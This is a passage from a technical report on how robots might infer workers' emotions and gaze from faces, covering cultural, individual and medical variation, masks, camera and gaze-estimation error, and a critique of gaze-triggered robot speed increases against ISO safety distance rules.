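Language and trust also complicate this research. Early researchers in New Guinea relied on translators, whose conversations with participants may have influenced the answers. Carlos Crivelli and the anthropologist Sergio Jarillo instead learned Kilivila and lived in the Trobriands, Crivelli for seven months and Jarillo for 21. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* recommends such long participation in daily life because looser contact gives poor insight. The Matemo results are less secure by that standard, since the pair spent only two months there.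 Crivelli and colleagues also acknowledge that the Trobrianders judged still photographs of white Westerners, and that adults might have answered differently.

Researchers can avoid supplying emotion words by letting people describe faces freely. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports that some Hadza people in Tanzania described faces with widened eyes as "looking", which is close to what a FACS coder would write. Six mentioned vision for the gasping face, the supposed fear expression, and four for a face with only the eyes widened, so the description was not specific to the gasping face.

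If everyone who labels the training pictures for a robot's software shares a culture, as in the worldwide video study, the software will apply that culture's interpretation of expressions to every face.

### Eye contact

Norms about gaze mainly govern how people look at one another, so they should hardly affect a robot that checks whether someone is looking at its gripper. They matter for a robot that has a face and treats eye contact as a sign of attention.

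In *Cultural Display Rules Drive Eye Gaze During Thinking* (2006), Anjanie McCarthy and colleagues asked people from Trinidad, Canada and Japan questions. When people knew the answer, the Trinidadians made the most eye contact and the Japanese the least. When they had to work the answer out, the Canadians and Trinidadians looked up and the Japanese looked down. A robot that applied a rule like the European one for cars, which counts gaze as distraction only if it drops far enough, might therefore wrongly classify a Japanese worker as distracted while she considered its question, but not a Canadian.

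Cultural norms may affect how people judge eye contact more than whether it catches their attention. In *Attention to Eye Contact in the West and East* (2013), Hironori Akechi and colleagues had Finnish and Japanese volunteers face a real person. A slowing heart is a sign that attention has shifted to something, and in both groups eye contact slowed the heart more than averted gaze did. But the Japanese volunteers tended to see the person looking at them as angrier, less approachable and less pleasant than the Finnish volunteers did.

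Both experiments used human partners. The Finnish research on a humanoid's gaze, described earlier, suggests that a robot's eyes can affect people in similar ways, but it did not compare cultures. Few studies have tested whether people apply their own culture's norms to machines, so a designer cannot safely assume that a worker who avoids her manager's eyes will also avoid eyes on a screen.

### Ordinary variation

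People who share a culture still differ widely in how expressive their faces are. In the large collection of video calls discussed earlier, software classified people's faces as happy 40 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of people fall outside the range from 16 to 64 per cent. These differences are also fairly stable. A person's score for facial movement in one conversation correlated at 0.74 with their average in other conversations. Between two conversations at least four months apart, the correlation was 0.55.

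Individuals may also differ in how closely their facial expressions match their feelings. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, filmed 148 Korean adults who sat alone and watched clips chosen to evoke joy, anxiety or sadness. The table gives the correlations between what people said they felt and software ratings of how strongly their faces showed positive or negative emotion.

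| Clips | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Anxiety | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Sadness | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The only statistically significant correlations were those for joy and the men's for anxiety. Choi and colleagues suggest that women may hold back their expressions when they feel threatened. The difference between the men's and women's correlations for anxiety could also be due to chance. With 75 men and 73 women, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the true correlations were equal.

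The difference in how much women and men express is better supported. During the anxiety clips, women reported more fear than men and their faces showed more negative expression. During the joyful clips, women's faces showed more positive expression, even though women and men reported similar joy. A robot with one threshold for everybody would therefore respond to women more often, sometimes when they felt no more than men did.

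Some false readings came from people's appearance rather than their facial movements. When the team checked participants with abnormally high scores, they found that the software had classified eyebrow shape or make-up as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear and the resting shape of the lips as disgust. They excluded seven people with such scores. A robot cannot exclude a worker with large eyes, and without correction it would keep treating her as frightened.

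### Conditions that alter the face or the eyes

Some medical conditions and disabilities weaken the assumed links much further. Most can produce errors in both directions.

| Condition | Possible missed alarm | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | A frightened person's face barely moves | The software takes a still face for sadness |
| Facial palsy | Paralysed muscles cannot show fear or surprise | The software takes a one-sided smile for contempt |
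| Autism | A frightened person does not make the expected face | Looking away during a conversation counts as distraction |
| Attention deficit disorder | The person looks at the arm while thinking of something else | Brief, restless glances count as distraction |
| Blindness | The eyes happen to point at an arm the person cannot see | The eyes point elsewhere while the person follows the arm by sound |
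| Strabismus | The turned eye points at the arm while the person looks elsewhere | The turned eye points away while the person looks at the arm |

Parkinson's disease reduces automatic facial movement, which doctors call facial masking, but the person may feel as much as before. Human observers often misjudge such faces as unfriendly or depressed, so software trained on observers' labels could learn the same mistake. Some people with Parkinson's also suddenly become unable to take a step. Users of the coffee robot froze only when it made an error, so a detector built on that result would mistake this symptom for a reaction to a robot error. Stopping the robot would still be the right response, because the person can't step aside.

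Bell's palsy, the most common form of facial palsy, weakens one side of the face, usually for weeks or months. The person may be unable to raise one brow or close one eye. If the nerve heals imperfectly, muscles can start to move together, so that a smile also narrows the eye. People with Möbius syndrome have facial paralysis from birth, often on both sides, and typically cannot move their eyes sideways. They turn their heads to look at things, so a robot has to combine head and eye direction to follow their gaze. Research by Kathleen Bogart and colleagues suggests that people born with facial paralysis express more through their voices and gestures than those who acquire it later, and a robot that used only the face would miss these signals.

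*Facial Expression Production in Autism* (2018), a meta-analysis by Dominic Trevisan, Maureen Hoskyn and Elina Birmingham, found that autistic people made facial expressions less often and for a shorter time than others, though not less intensely. Many autistic people also find eye contact uncomfortable, and some listen better when they look away. This mostly affects robots that rely on eye contact, since an autistic worker still has to look at a gripper to see exactly where it is.

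A robot can interpret a long look away in the same way whether or not a worker has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A worker with ADHD who has gazed out of the window for five seconds sees the robot's arm no better than her colleagues would. Shorter glances are harder to interpret. Douglas Munoz and colleagues found in *Altered Control of Visual Fixation and Saccadic Eye Movements in Attention-Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2003) that people with ADHD had more difficulty keeping their eyes still. They also tend to report more mind wandering, so a steady gaze at the arm is weaker evidence that they are paying attention to it.

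Blindness disrupts gaze far more than expression. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham compared blind judo fighters at the Paralympics with sighted fighters and found that they made much the same faces after winning or losing (*Spontaneous Facial Expressions of Emotion of Congenitally and Noncongenitally Blind Individuals*, 2009). Basic emotion theorists value this result because people born blind cannot have learned expressions by watching others. A blind worker's face may therefore be as informative as anyone's, but she can react only to what she hears or feels, so her face will stay calm if the robot's arm moves silently. Many people who count as blind have some sight, so a robot cannot assume that their gaze is uninformative.

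In people with strabismus, or a squint, the two eyes do not point at the same place. If one eye aims at the gripper and the other turns 15 degrees outwards, software that averages the two will be wrong by 7.5 degrees. At a distance of 60 centimetres, that is an error of about eight centimetres, enough to miss a small gripper. OpenFace 3.0 gives separate angles for each eye, but a developer would still need to know which eye the person is using, and some people switch between them.

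### What calibration can repair

Personal calibration works best for gaze. The worker looks at several marks at known positions, and the software measures how far off its estimates are. This corrects for a constant squint and for ordinary differences between people's eyes, and the robot can check the result against the known positions. Calibration does not help if the squint comes and goes, and it cannot show whether the worker notices what she looks at.

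A personal baseline for the face corrects for permanent features, such as large eyes, and for how much the face usually moves. Suppose one worker's brows normally vary by 2 millimetres, measured as a standard deviation, and rise by 6 when she is startled, while another's vary by 0.5 millimetres and rise by 1.5. An alarm set at 4 millimetres would always miss the second worker's movement, but both movements are three standard deviations from the person's own average. If the camera adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the first worker's movement falls to 6 / √(2² + 1²), or 2.7 standard deviations, and the second's to 1.5 / √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.3. Calibration therefore helps people whose faces move little only to the extent that the camera can measure small movements, and it cannot help if a muscle does not move at all.

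The best direct evidence for training on an individual's face is still the failure-video experiment described earlier, which did not test whether the improvement lasted beyond one session. The correlation of 0.55 over four months suggests that a person's baseline would become less accurate over time, although some of the change reflects chance variation between single conversations. Illness can change a person's facial movement much faster. In Parkinson's disease, it may vary within a day as medication takes effect and wears off, and during recovery from Bell's palsy it changes from week to week.

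Calibrating an emotion label for a person is harder than recording her baseline, because the software needs examples of her being afraid. The robot's owner would have to frighten her or ask her to report when she was frightened. Such reports are least reliable from people with alexithymia, who have trouble putting feelings into words. Emma Kinnaird and colleagues estimated in *Investigating Alexithymia in Autism* (2019) that about half of autistic people have it, compared with about 5 per cent of others.

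The simplest adjustment for culture, rescaling facial movements within each country, is also the best supported. When Cowen and colleagues did this, their American model began to predict average Japanese feelings. A personal baseline would also correct for how strongly people move their faces, without any information about culture. The accented lists go further by changing which movements count towards each emotion, so the robot would need to know which list suits the worker. So far, these lists have only improved predictions of viewers' labels.

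Software should not guess which list applies to someone from their appearance. The adopted girls would have been given the wrong list, and anyone who has lived abroad for a long time might be too. Asking people about their background is better, but a category such as "East Asian" covers people with very different habits.

All these remedies require the robot to recognise the worker and retrieve data about her face or eyes, and that data may reveal a disability. They would not help a first-time visitor to the workshop. It would be simpler to let anyone opt out of having their face or gaze used, without giving a reason. If the robot uses these signals to make the arm more cautious, a person who opts out would lose some extra caution but keep the protection of the arm's distance sensors and force limits. If it uses them to let the arm speed up, the arm would never speed up for that person.

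## Covered faces, viewing angle and camera error

Calibration helps only while the camera can see the worker's face. In a workshop she may wear a dust mask, safety glasses or a helmet, and she spends much of the shift bent over the bench. Even when her face is in full view, software misses some of its movements and misjudges her gaze direction by several degrees. These errors occur before the robot interprets her face or gaze, so they affect it whichever psychological theory is right.

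### What a covering hides

| Covering | Facial movements it can hide | Effect on gaze estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Nose wrinkling and everything around the mouth, including AUs 12, 20, 23 and 26 | Eyes stay visible, but landmarks that help to show the head's rotation disappear |
| Safety glasses | Lid movements (AUs 5 and 7) behind reflections or thick rims | Reflections can cover the iris |
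| Sunglasses | Lid movements and, behind large frames, the brows | The iris may disappear, which leaves only the head's direction |
| Helmet or cap | Brow movements (AUs 1, 2 and 4), behind the brim or in its shadow | The brim covers the eyes when the head tilts down |
| Beard | Small movements of the lips and chin, such as AU 23 | Little |
| Hand | Anything behind it | Can cover one or both eyes |

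According to *The effect of masks on the recognition of facial expressions*, a mask hides about 60 to 70 per cent of the facial area that matters for expressing emotion. Some of the movements that basic emotion theory predicts remain visible above the mask. For surprise, these are the raised brows and raised upper eyelids (AUs 1, 2 and 5). For fear, they are the same movements plus the lowered brows and tightened eyelids (AUs 4 and 7). For anger, the mask hides the tightened lips (AU 23), and the movements still visible are the lowered brows, the raised upper eyelids and, on lists that include AU 7, the tightened eyelids, all of which also belong to fear.

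*Face masks impair facial emotion recognition and induce specific emotion confusions* (Rinck, Primbs and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which people named the expressions that actors had posed for photographs, half of which showed a mask. They were right about 88 per cent of the uncovered faces and 68 per cent of the masked ones. Masks impaired recognition of disgust most, followed by fear and surprise, and had no significant effect on anger. In an experiment by Carbon, described in *Masked emotions*, viewers mistook disgust for anger in almost 40 per cent of cases when the faces wore masks and in 2 per cent when they did not. The mask hides the wrinkled nose and raised lip of disgust, and the area around the eyes looks much like anger.

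Studies disagree on how much masks impair the recognition of fear. *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation* lists several in which masks had barely any effect, whereas Rinck and colleagues found a large drop in recognition. Masks may also affect software more or less than they affect people, depending on whether its training pictures included masks, so a developer would have to test it on masked faces.

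### Why the label stays confident

Viewers in several of the mask experiments felt less sure of their answers when the face wore a mask, although Grenville and Dwyer (2022), in *Face masks have emotion-dependent dissociable effects on accuracy and confidence*, report that confidence and accuracy do not always change together. The confidence of a classifier need not fall at all. Typically, the program calculates a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

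p(label) = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a face scores 4 for fear, 2 for surprise and 0 for each of six other labels. The formula gives fear a probability of 80 per cent. If a mask lowers all eight scores by 3, fear still gets 80 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, even if the image contains no face.

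*HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (Savchenko and Tsypliakova, 2026) describes a program that labels every frame of everyday video as neutral, one of six emotions or "other". If the first network's confidence is below a threshold, typically 80 to 90 per cent, a second network chooses the label. The program never withholds a label because of low confidence. "Other" covers further expressions, so a robot can't take it to mean that the face was hidden. "Neutral" is more dangerous, because a designer may treat it as calm. Viewers in Carbon's study also mistook emotional faces for neutral ones more often when the faces were masked.

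### Facial movements in everyday video

By 2017, software could identify action units with more than 90 per cent accuracy on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. On the everyday images of that year's EmotioNet challenge, accuracy was below 83 per cent and F1 was below .65. F1 is high only if most of the movements a program reports are real and it reports most of the real movements. It is more informative than accuracy because a program that never reported a rare movement would have high accuracy but an F1 of zero.

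Savchenko and Tsypliakova give recent scores for 12 action units in Aff-Wild2, a collection of unconstrained videos. The organisers' reference program has an average F1 of .39, Savchenko and Tsypliakova's program has .547, and the best program they list has .58. An F1 of .547 could mean that 45 of every 100 movements the program reported never happened and that it missed 45 of every 100 real ones. A program that used only the soundtrack scored .313. Reporting a movement in every frame would give an F1 of .33 if the movement were present in a fifth of them.

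The recent gains come mainly from networks pretrained on very large collections of pictures, and from combining neighbouring frames. The top score has risen slowly since the 2024 contest, where the best listed program reached .576. The EmotioNet and Aff-Wild2 scores come from different material, so the fall from .65 to .58 does not mean that software has become worse.

A live robot would probably do worse than these programs. The organisers supplied pictures already cropped to the face, so the programs didn't have to find it, as a robot in a cluttered workshop would. Savchenko and Tsypliakova also smooth each frame's result using the frames before and after it. The smoothing raised one version's score from .527 to .54, but a robot would have to wait for the later frames.

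### How far a gaze estimate misses

An error in gaze direction matters more the farther away the worker's target is. If the estimate is wrong by an angle θ and the target is at distance d from her eyes, the estimated gaze point misses by about

d × tan θ

| Error | Miss at 60 cm | Miss at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5° | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| 5° | 5 cm | 17 cm |
| 10° | 11 cm | 35 cm |
| 15° | 16 cm | 54 cm |
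| 20° | 22 cm | 73 cm |

Suppose a worker looks at the centre of a gripper 15 cm across. The estimated gaze point will land on the gripper only if it is off by less than 7.5 cm. That allows an error of about 7 degrees when the gripper is 60 cm from the worker's eyes, but only about 2 degrees at 2 m.

*FlexGaze* (Li and Soleymani, 2026) compared gaze estimators for ordinary cameras on eight collections of images, and none came close to an error of 2 degrees. The larger version of the paper's own program had average errors of about 3.5 to 6 degrees on six collections, most of them recorded in laboratories or in front of screens. On the other two, Gaze360 and GFIE, which show people in more varied poses and settings, the error was about 11 degrees even when the software could find the face. At a distance of 2 m, an 11-degree error puts the estimated gaze point about 39 cm from the true one.

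Those figures overstate the program's accuracy on new collections, because its training included other images from the same eight collections. When Li and Soleymani left three of them out of the final training, the error rose from 6.2 to 10.2 degrees on RT-GENE and from 11.1 to 14.3 degrees on GFIE, both recorded indoors. It hardly changed on the third. The training would also include no images from a robot's new workshop, so a designer should expect an error of 10 to 14 degrees there unless a local test shows otherwise. Four older programs did worse on GFIE than always guessing the average direction would.

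A separate problem is that the eyes occupy fewer pixels when a person is farther from the camera. With a 70-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, an iris 12 mm across covers about 33 pixels at half a metre, and a 5-degree turn of the eye moves it by two or three pixels. At 2 m, the iris covers about eight pixels, and the same turn moves it by less than one.

### Looking down at the bench

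In the most relevant test for a robot arm, Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026, *Gaze4HRI*) mounted a camera on the wrist of a UR5 arm and filmed 52 people looking at the camera or at marked points on a table. They tested five kinds of program without adapting them to the setting. The best, PureGaze, had an average error of about 5 degrees when people looked into the camera.

For points on the table, the error grew as people looked down more steeply, because the upper lid then covers much of the eye. It was 6.9 degrees for the row farthest from them, 8.8 for the middle row and 15 for the nearest. Every program had this weakness. A worker handling a screw in front of her looks mostly at the nearest part of the bench, where the robot's estimate is least accurate. Sezer and colleagues suggest adding a second camera below eye level.

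Light and head angle affected some programs more than others. PureGaze's error stayed between 10 and 12 degrees as the lamp dimmed from full brightness to a tenth of that, but MCGaze's rose from 13 degrees at half brightness to 19 in the dimmest light. Moving the camera through a 60-degree arc made little difference to PureGaze's error but added about 3 degrees to GazeTR's.

The estimators differed most when people kept their heads still and looked to the side. For each extra degree between head and gaze, PureGaze's error grew by 0.05 degrees and MCGaze's by 0.99. An estimator whose error grows by nearly one degree per degree is in effect measuring head direction rather than gaze. If the worker faces her box and glances 25 degrees sideways at the gripper, it will miss the glance.

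A program that does well in one setting may do poorly in another. PureGaze, the best choice at this table, was among the four programs that did worse than a constant answer on GFIE. Sezer and colleagues removed frames in which people blinked, but a working robot has to deal with blinks.

### Errors that differ between people

In *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026), two programs estimated where 58 adults were looking from 30 to 70 cm away, without personal calibration. Their average errors were 5.8 and 7.8 cm, but each was off by only about 2.3 cm for the person it tracked most accurately. The paper attributes part of the variation between people to head position, spectacle prescriptions and the angle between the eye's optical axis and its line of sight. That angle differs between people and a camera can't see it, but calibration can correct for it.

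In Sezer and colleagues' study, 24 of the participants at the robot's table wore glasses. The researchers pooled them with the other participants in their main results, so the effect of glasses remains unclear. The participants' median age was 22 and the oldest was 57, so older workers are almost untested.

Eye shape probably matters, because a narrow eye opening hides part of the iris, just as a lowered lid does. An iris is about 12 mm high, so a 6 mm opening shows at most half of it. This is a reason to expect larger errors with narrower openings, but a designer needs measurements for each group.

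The best-known measurements of error by skin tone come from *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. A program with a good overall score can therefore still perform very poorly for some people, but the study didn't measure how much gaze or action-unit errors differ by skin tone.

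Car makers have to consider these differences to earn a good safety rating. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points for driver monitoring only if the manufacturer supplies evidence that the system works for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all six skin types on a standard scale and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm. A system can meet this requirement and still make larger errors for some groups than for others, so a robot builder would learn more from separate error figures for each group.

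### What the head and body can replace

If sunglasses hide the eyes, software can still estimate which way the head is facing. A study for the European Commission calls eye tracking the most accurate method for drivers but accepts coarser visual cues when something covers the eyes. A camera that sees only the head misses glances made mainly with the eyes. Euro NCAP calls these "lizard" movements and distinguishes them from "owl" movements, in which the head turns first and the eyes follow.

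Li and Soleymani also measured how well software can estimate gaze from the head when it can't find a usable face, for instance when the person is seen from behind. No usable face was found in 12 per cent of the Gaze360 test images and 14 per cent of the GFIE test images. For these images, their program's average errors were about 20 and 16 degrees respectively, less than half the error from always guessing the same direction. That is accurate enough to tell whether someone is facing the robot or the opposite wall, but not whether she is looking at the gripper or the box beside it.

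Head direction is better evidence that a worker is not looking at the gripper than that she is. Li and Soleymani excluded estimates from their training data if the eyes pointed more than 60 degrees to the side of the head's direction, a limit based on how far eyes can turn. A worker whose head points 90 degrees away from the gripper is therefore almost certainly not looking at it, but one whose head points straight at it may still be looking at something else.

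Head direction is also useful when the eyes are visible. In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026), adding it consistently made gaze estimates more accurate, with the largest gain on Gaze360. A mask hides a tightened lip, but posture still shows reactions such as the freezing and reaching in seen at the coffee robot.

### "Unknown" as a separate answer

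A robot's software should be able to report that the face or eyes are not visible enough to assess. If it reports "calm" or "attentive" in those cases, the controller can't distinguish a worker who is watching the arm from one whose face is behind a shelf.

Faces also tend to be hidden when people are in danger. A worker who turns her back hides her face and can no longer see the arm, and one who raises a hand to protect herself may cover her face as the arm approaches. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 1,000 moments are dangerous, and the camera loses the face in half of those but in only a tenth of the others. It then loses the face in 5 dangerous moments and 99 harmless ones. The chance of danger is 4.8 per cent when the face is hidden and 0.6 per cent when it is visible, so a program that reports "calm" for a hidden face does so when danger is more than eight times as likely.

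Some gaze programs already output a measure of uncertainty. Li and Soleymani's network gives a concentration, κ, with each estimated direction. A high κ means that the true direction is probably close to the estimate. If κ is well calibrated, the average error in radians is roughly √(π / 2κ), or about 7 degrees for a κ of 100 and 23 degrees for a κ of 10. The robot could report "unknown" whenever κ fell below a limit. The developer would first have to check that κ falls when the worker puts on goggles or a helmet, since a network's uncertainty estimates can also be wrong.

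Car tests deal with covered faces better than most robot experiments do, though their requirements differ. The European Commission's rules on distraction warnings let a manufacturer use a test driver with no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair, so a system could pass the driving test without being tried on a driver who has any of these. The manufacturer must document the system's limits and tell drivers that it may work poorly when too little of the face is visible, but written information is enough.

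Euro NCAP asks for more.

| Covering or obstacle | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Clear glasses, including thick rims | Work |
| Face mask | Work |
| Short or long beard | Work |
| Dark sunglasses | Work, or tell the driver that it doesn't |
| Hat or cap | Work, or tell the driver that it doesn't |
| Long fringe or thick eyelash make-up | Work, or tell the driver that it doesn't |
| Hand on top of the steering wheel | Work, or tell the driver that it doesn't |

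In each warning or intervention test in Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the driver wears one randomly chosen accessory: a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a mask. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the driver also blocks its view with a hand for at least ten seconds. Sunglasses count as dark if they let through less than 15 per cent of the light the camera uses. A lens that looks black to a person may not count, because it may be nearly clear to an infrared camera.

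The system has ten seconds to tell the driver that it has stopped working, which would be far too long for a robot arm.

Under Euro NCAP's protocol, cars earn points for warning or braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted, and manufacturers may choose to have this earlier response tested with the driver's state "unknown". The protocol also lets cars reduce or suppress lane-keeping interventions when the driver is attentive. If a car classified drivers with hidden faces as attentive, it could withdraw this help even if they were distracted.

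If the controller treated every hidden face as frightened or distracted, a worker in a dust mask would slow the arm all day and have a reason to take the mask off. When the expression is "unknown", the controller should instead rely on the distance sensors and speed limits that protect her without a view of her face.

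## Robots that change speed or path when a person looks away

Some designers would use a worker's gaze only to restrict a robot, while others would also let the robot move faster or come closer than the ordinary limits allow when she seems to be watching.

Manzardo and colleagues argue for raising a robot arm's speed limit while a person watches it. Their arm ran at up to twice its normal speed when people looked at its gripper. Designers usually keep an arm slow to make collisions rarer and milder, but this reduces the factory's output. The limit has to suit a worker who has not noticed the arm. If someone watching the gripper can avoid the arm, they reason, it can run faster beside her without endangering her. A rule that instead slows the arm below its normal speed when she looks away can only reduce output, so a factory has less reason to want one.

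Using gaze to restrict a robot's motion is safer than using it to relax the robot's limits, because a robot that misjudges a worker's attention will still keep to its ordinary limits. If gaze can relax those limits, the same mistake may let the robot exceed them beside someone who hasn't noticed.

### An arm that speeds up when the worker watches it

Each of the 26 people in the Italian experiment first built at least six boxes for practice. They then built six more under each of three conditions, in random order. The arm kept its normal speed in one condition, adjusted its speed to the person's gaze in another, and adjusted it to both gaze and pupil width in the third.

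The gaze rule uses the distance d between the gripper and the point the person is looking at, measured within her field of view. If R is the distance at which the gripper leaves that field, the controller multiplies the normal speed by

α = αmax − 3(αmax − 1)(d/R)² + 2(αmax − 1)(d/R)³

The team set αmax to 2, so the arm moved at twice its normal speed when the person looked straight at the gripper, 1.84 times when the gripper was a quarter of the way to the edge of her view, and 1.5 times when it was halfway. At the edge α reaches 1, and it stays there however far she turns away, so the arm moved at its normal speed, and no slower, even when her back was to it.

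Manzardo and colleagues set the normal speed as high as ISO/TS 15066 allows for an arm that may touch a person's hand, wrist or forearm. This was 0.73 metres per second for most movements and 0.42 while the arm held a wall of the box. A steady look could double these speeds to 1.46 and 0.84. When the system also used pupil width, the maximum was three times normal, or 2.19 and 1.26. The team acknowledges that these higher speeds exceed the specification's recommendations, but says that its risk assessment and safety measures kept the risk tolerable.

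Pupils widen with mental effort, so the team used their average width to adjust αmax after each box:

new αmax = 1 + (old αmax − 1) × (baseline width / measured width)

If a person's pupils were 10 per cent wider than at baseline, an αmax of 2 would fall to 1.91 for the next box. The published formula then takes the larger of this value and 3, so αmax could never fall below 3. Since the text calls 3 an upper bound, the formula should presumably take the smaller value.

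The eye-tracking glasses made gaze much easier to measure than a bench camera would have. They record the scene from the wearer's viewpoint, so the software doesn't have to work out where her head is. A bench camera would make larger errors, which could cause the arm to speed up at the wrong moments.

| Average result | Normal speed | Gaze | Gaze and pupil width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per box | 142.66 s | 120.86 s | 117.08 s |
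| Assembly errors | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Fluency of the teamwork, out of 7 | 5.63 | 6.19 | 6.22 |
| Usability, out of 5 | 4.27 | 4.43 | 4.50 |
| Acceptance, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.18 | 4.20 |
| Spread of gaze, relative to baseline | 1.065 | 1.017 | 1.008 |

Output rose from about 25 boxes an hour to 30 when the robot used gaze, and to 31 when it also used pupil width. The differences in errors and acceptance could be due to chance.

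The team measured the spread of people's gaze as entropy and used it to estimate both their mental workload and how reliable the arm seemed to them, because earlier studies had linked a wider spread to harder work and less reliable robots. But the gaze rule gives people a reason to look at the gripper, which by itself narrows the spread, even if their work is no easier. Someone who divides her looks equally among four places has a gaze entropy of 2 bits. If she gives half of her looks to one place and divides the rest equally among the other three, the entropy falls to 1.79 bits.

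A more serious gap is that the study had no condition in which the arm ran faster regardless of gaze. Such an arm might have saved as much time and pleased people as much. Manzardo and colleagues answer a related objection, that the normal speed was too slow, by pointing out that it was the highest the specification allowed. They also argue that a slow starting speed could not explain the further gain when they added pupil width. But the condition with pupil width also raised the arm's maximum speed from two to three times the normal speed, so the arm could have saved time just by moving faster.

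A fair comparison would use an arm that ran at a constant higher speed and took as long per box as the gaze-controlled arm. Fewer near misses with the gaze-controlled arm would be the best argument yet for relaxing, because they would show that the rule shifts fast movement to moments when people can cope with it.

### Whether watching the arm lowers the risk

Manzardo and colleagues did not include contacts or near misses among their outcomes. Even a count of zero would have been weak evidence of safety. If there had been no contacts in the 156 boxes that people built under the gaze rule, the true rate could still have been as high as one contact in every 52 boxes, at 95 per cent confidence. At 121 seconds a box, that is four or five contacts in an eight-hour shift.

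Watching the robot probably makes contact somewhat less likely, since a worker who sees the gripper coming can move her hand. But a faster arm hits harder, with four times the kinetic energy at double the speed and nine times at triple. Watching would have to cut the chance of contact to a quarter at double speed, or a ninth at triple speed, to keep the average contact energy per shift from rising. A faster arm also leaves less time to dodge. If a worker needs a quarter of a second to start moving, the arm travels 18 cm in that time at 0.73 metres per second, 37 cm at 1.46 and 55 cm at 2.19.

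The speed limits that the arm exceeded are meant to prevent injury when contact happens, not to make contact unlikely. Where a person is looking doesn't affect how hard a blow her hand can take. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that people and robot arms can touch under this kind of protection, for instance when someone involuntarily reaches into the work area.

A worker can look at the gripper without noticing what it is doing, just as radiologists looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. Under the gaze rule, the arm also speeds up whether she is looking because she is waiting for a part or because the gripper has just done something odd and she is afraid of it.

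### The distance rule in the ISO standard

A robot can run fast at some times and slowly at others without any inference about a worker's mind. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away she is, and the robot slows or stops early enough that she can't reach it while it is moving. The minimum distance between them is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, respectively.

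Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches her at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. She covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and, if it slows at a steady rate, another 0.15 metres while braking. The minimum distance is therefore 0.89 metres before the allowances for reach and measurement error.

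| Robot's speed | Time to stop at the same braking rate | Minimum distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.49 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.89 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.92 m |

The robot can thus run at full speed while she is three metres away, and has to slow down as she comes closer.

The formula comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), also called ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, its content is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot workplaces. A designer should take the exact terms and allowances from the current edition of that standard, which ISO (2025) published in February.

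No term in the formula depends on attention, so the minimum distance is the same whether a worker is staring at the arm or reading her phone. In the example, the person's movement accounts for 0.64 m of the 0.89 m minimum. If the controller were programmed to treat anyone looking at the arm as stationary, the minimum would drop to 0.25 m. But a worker who then stepped forward to catch a falling screw could walk into the arm before it stopped.

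Facial reactions would also be a poor trigger for the stop itself. In the example, each extra second before the robot reacts adds 2.6 m to the distance. The program that detected the dropped pasta from people's faces typically took 3.25 seconds, which would add more than 8 m.

Adapting to distance can bring some of the benefits that Manzardo's team found with gaze. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) describes an arm that changed its speed and movements according to how close the operator was. People reported less mental effort and more comfort and trust than with an arm that did not adapt. The team also measured pupil width, but only to evaluate the result.

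Distance monitoring is poorly suited to a shared bench. A worker who passes parts to an arm is nearly always within 0.89 m of it, so the arm would have to move very slowly or stop. Such arms usually rely on speed and force limits instead, as the Italian one did, and factories that use them this way have the strongest reason to want those limits relaxed.

A gaze tracker that can raise a speed limit becomes part of the robot's safety system. The sensor maker SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard bases the required reliability of each safety function on the risk, whereas the previous edition often required performance level d for all of them. That level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. Manzardo and colleagues say that a factory version of their system would need a certifiable data link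 between the glasses and the robot. It would also need markers on the arm to identify which robot the wearer is looking at. Engineers can probably supply both, but neither helps if the wearer looks at the robot without noticing it.

### Other signals and other responses

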